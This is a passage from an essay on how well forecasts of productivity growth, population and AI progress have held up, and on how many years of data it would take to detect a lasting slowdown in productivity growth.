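Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility has made a similar one-sided error on productivity. After its creation in 2010, it repeatedly forecast that growth in output per hour would soon return to around 2 percent a year, its pace before the financial crisis. Growth stayed well below 1 percent for most of the decade. The office cut its forecast by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year in 2017, and cut it again in 2025. Fernald made the opposite error in 2016, when he expected the slow growth that began in 2004 to continue, but growth picked up. Nobody has found a reliable way to tell in advance whether a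 period of slow growth will last.

### How good are population projections?

UN projections of total population have a good record over several decades. In 1957 the UN projected that the world would have about 6.3 billion people in 2000, and it had about 6.1 billion. Most people who will be alive in 30 years are already alive or will be born to people alive today, so large errors take time to build up.

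Demographers have struggled to predict turning points in fertility. They missed the baby boom and nearly missed the later fall in birth rates in poor countries. They had long predicted that birth rates there would fall about 20 years after death rates did. By 1973 this had not happened, and Fogel recalls that leading demographers were starting to declare the theory wrong just as birth rates began to fall sharply. Between 1970 and 2003, fertility fell from 5.2 to 1.3 children per woman in South Korea and from 5.0 to 1.7 in Thailand.

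The UN's recent population projections have been too high. In 2017 it projected 11.2 billion people for 2100, and it lowered this to 10.9 billion in 2019, 10.4 billion in 2022 and 10.2 billion in 2024. Economists' productivity forecasts have been both too high and too low, but for two decades official demographers have mostly expected too many births. If that continues, there will be fewer potential researchers than the official projections imply.

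### Have forecasters of an AI boom done better?

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argued in their 2014 book *The Second Machine Age* that the productivity slowdown was temporary and that AI, among other things, would drive further progress. Gordon doubted that robots, AI and driverless cars would match the inventions of the previous 40 years. In 2021 Brynjolfsson and Gordon bet $400 on future productivity growth. Brynjolfsson wins if growth in output per hour in US business outside farming averages more than 1.8 percent a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029.

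Brynjolfsson is ahead in his bet. Growth averaged 2.13 percent a year between 2019 and 2024, so he would win with about 1.5 percent a year over the rest of the decade. It is less clear that AI is the cause, and he could win even if it is not. Federal Reserve economists found that most of the increase came before firms were using generative AI widely. The Social Security Administration's figures for the whole economy imply growth of about 1.9 percent a year up to 2024 and only 1.3 percent in 2025, when many more firms were using it. The 2025 figure is an estimate, and one year is weak evidence, but so far the timing does not suggest an AI boom.

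Most of the more specific AI forecasts have not yet been evaluated. Goldman Sachs's forecast covers the decade after wide adoption, which has no agreed start date. Acemoglu's forecast specifies dates, but its predicted effect of 0.07 percentage points a year is too small to detect in the data.

Forecasts of what AI can do are easier to check. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of these forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Professional forecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that the best system would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, but the best score had already reached 94 percent by September.

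Past underestimates of AI progress are a strong reason to distrust any growth forecast that assumes slow progress in AI, but they don't show that forecasts of fast economic growth are right. An AI system can go from solving a third of a set of problems to solving nearly all of them without any firm changing how it operates. Revenue is a better guide to economic effects, and most people underestimated that too. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. That is still only about 0.3 percent of the $31 trillion US GDP, and some of the revenue comes from abroad.

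Forecasters who were right about AI have also yet to be tested on the harder question of how AI progress affects economic growth. In the Karger survey, forecasters who were told to assume the same AI progress still disagreed widely about growth. Someone could correctly predict how capable next year's AI models will be and still be wrong about how soon hospitals, builders and tax offices get more done.

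### How long would it take to detect a slowdown?

Under simple assumptions, a generation of data is enough to tell whether long-run productivity growth is 1 or 2 percent. Suppose the rate is fixed at one of these values and each year's growth differs from it at random, typically by 1.5 percentage points. Over 24 years these differences mostly cancel out, so an economist who picks whichever rate is closer to the average will be wrong only one time in 20.

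Those assumptions do not fit the historical record. By this reasoning, economists in 1995 had nearly enough data to conclude that the slowdown that began in 1973 was permanent. But growth in output per hour was then roughly twice as fast for the next nine years.

Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, developed a method that allows for such long swings, including drift in the underlying rate. In a 2014 draft quoted in Lindsey's volume, they estimated a 90 percent chance that output per hour outside farming would grow by an average of 0.7 to 3.3 percent a year over the next 25 years.

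With the trustees' sector weights, that is about 0.6 to 2.7 percent for the whole economy. The official projections for the United States, from CBO's 1.32 percent to the White House's 2.4 percent, fall within this range. So does the 0.7 to 1.0 percent that Jones's model gives if research effort grows by 1 to 3 percent a year. Even 25 years of data might therefore not rule any of them out.

Müller and Watson's range for growth in business outside farming is centered on 2 percent. If the range narrows with the square root of the number of years, as it would for purely random errors, growth would have to average 1 percent for about 42 years to fall outside it. An economy with a true rate of 1 percent would have only an even chance of averaging 1 percent or less over that period, because luck can also raise growth. Increasing that chance to 19 in 20 would take four times as long, or about 170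 years. These times are probably too short, because a slow drift in the underlying rate does not cancel out as random errors do.

A larger slowdown could be detected sooner. If growth fell immediately from 2 percent to Jones's 0.3 percent, the same calculation gives an even chance of detecting it after about 15 years and a 19-in-20 chance after nearly 60. But Jones expects the growth of ideas to decline gradually. In his model, it would still be well above its long-run rate after half a century.
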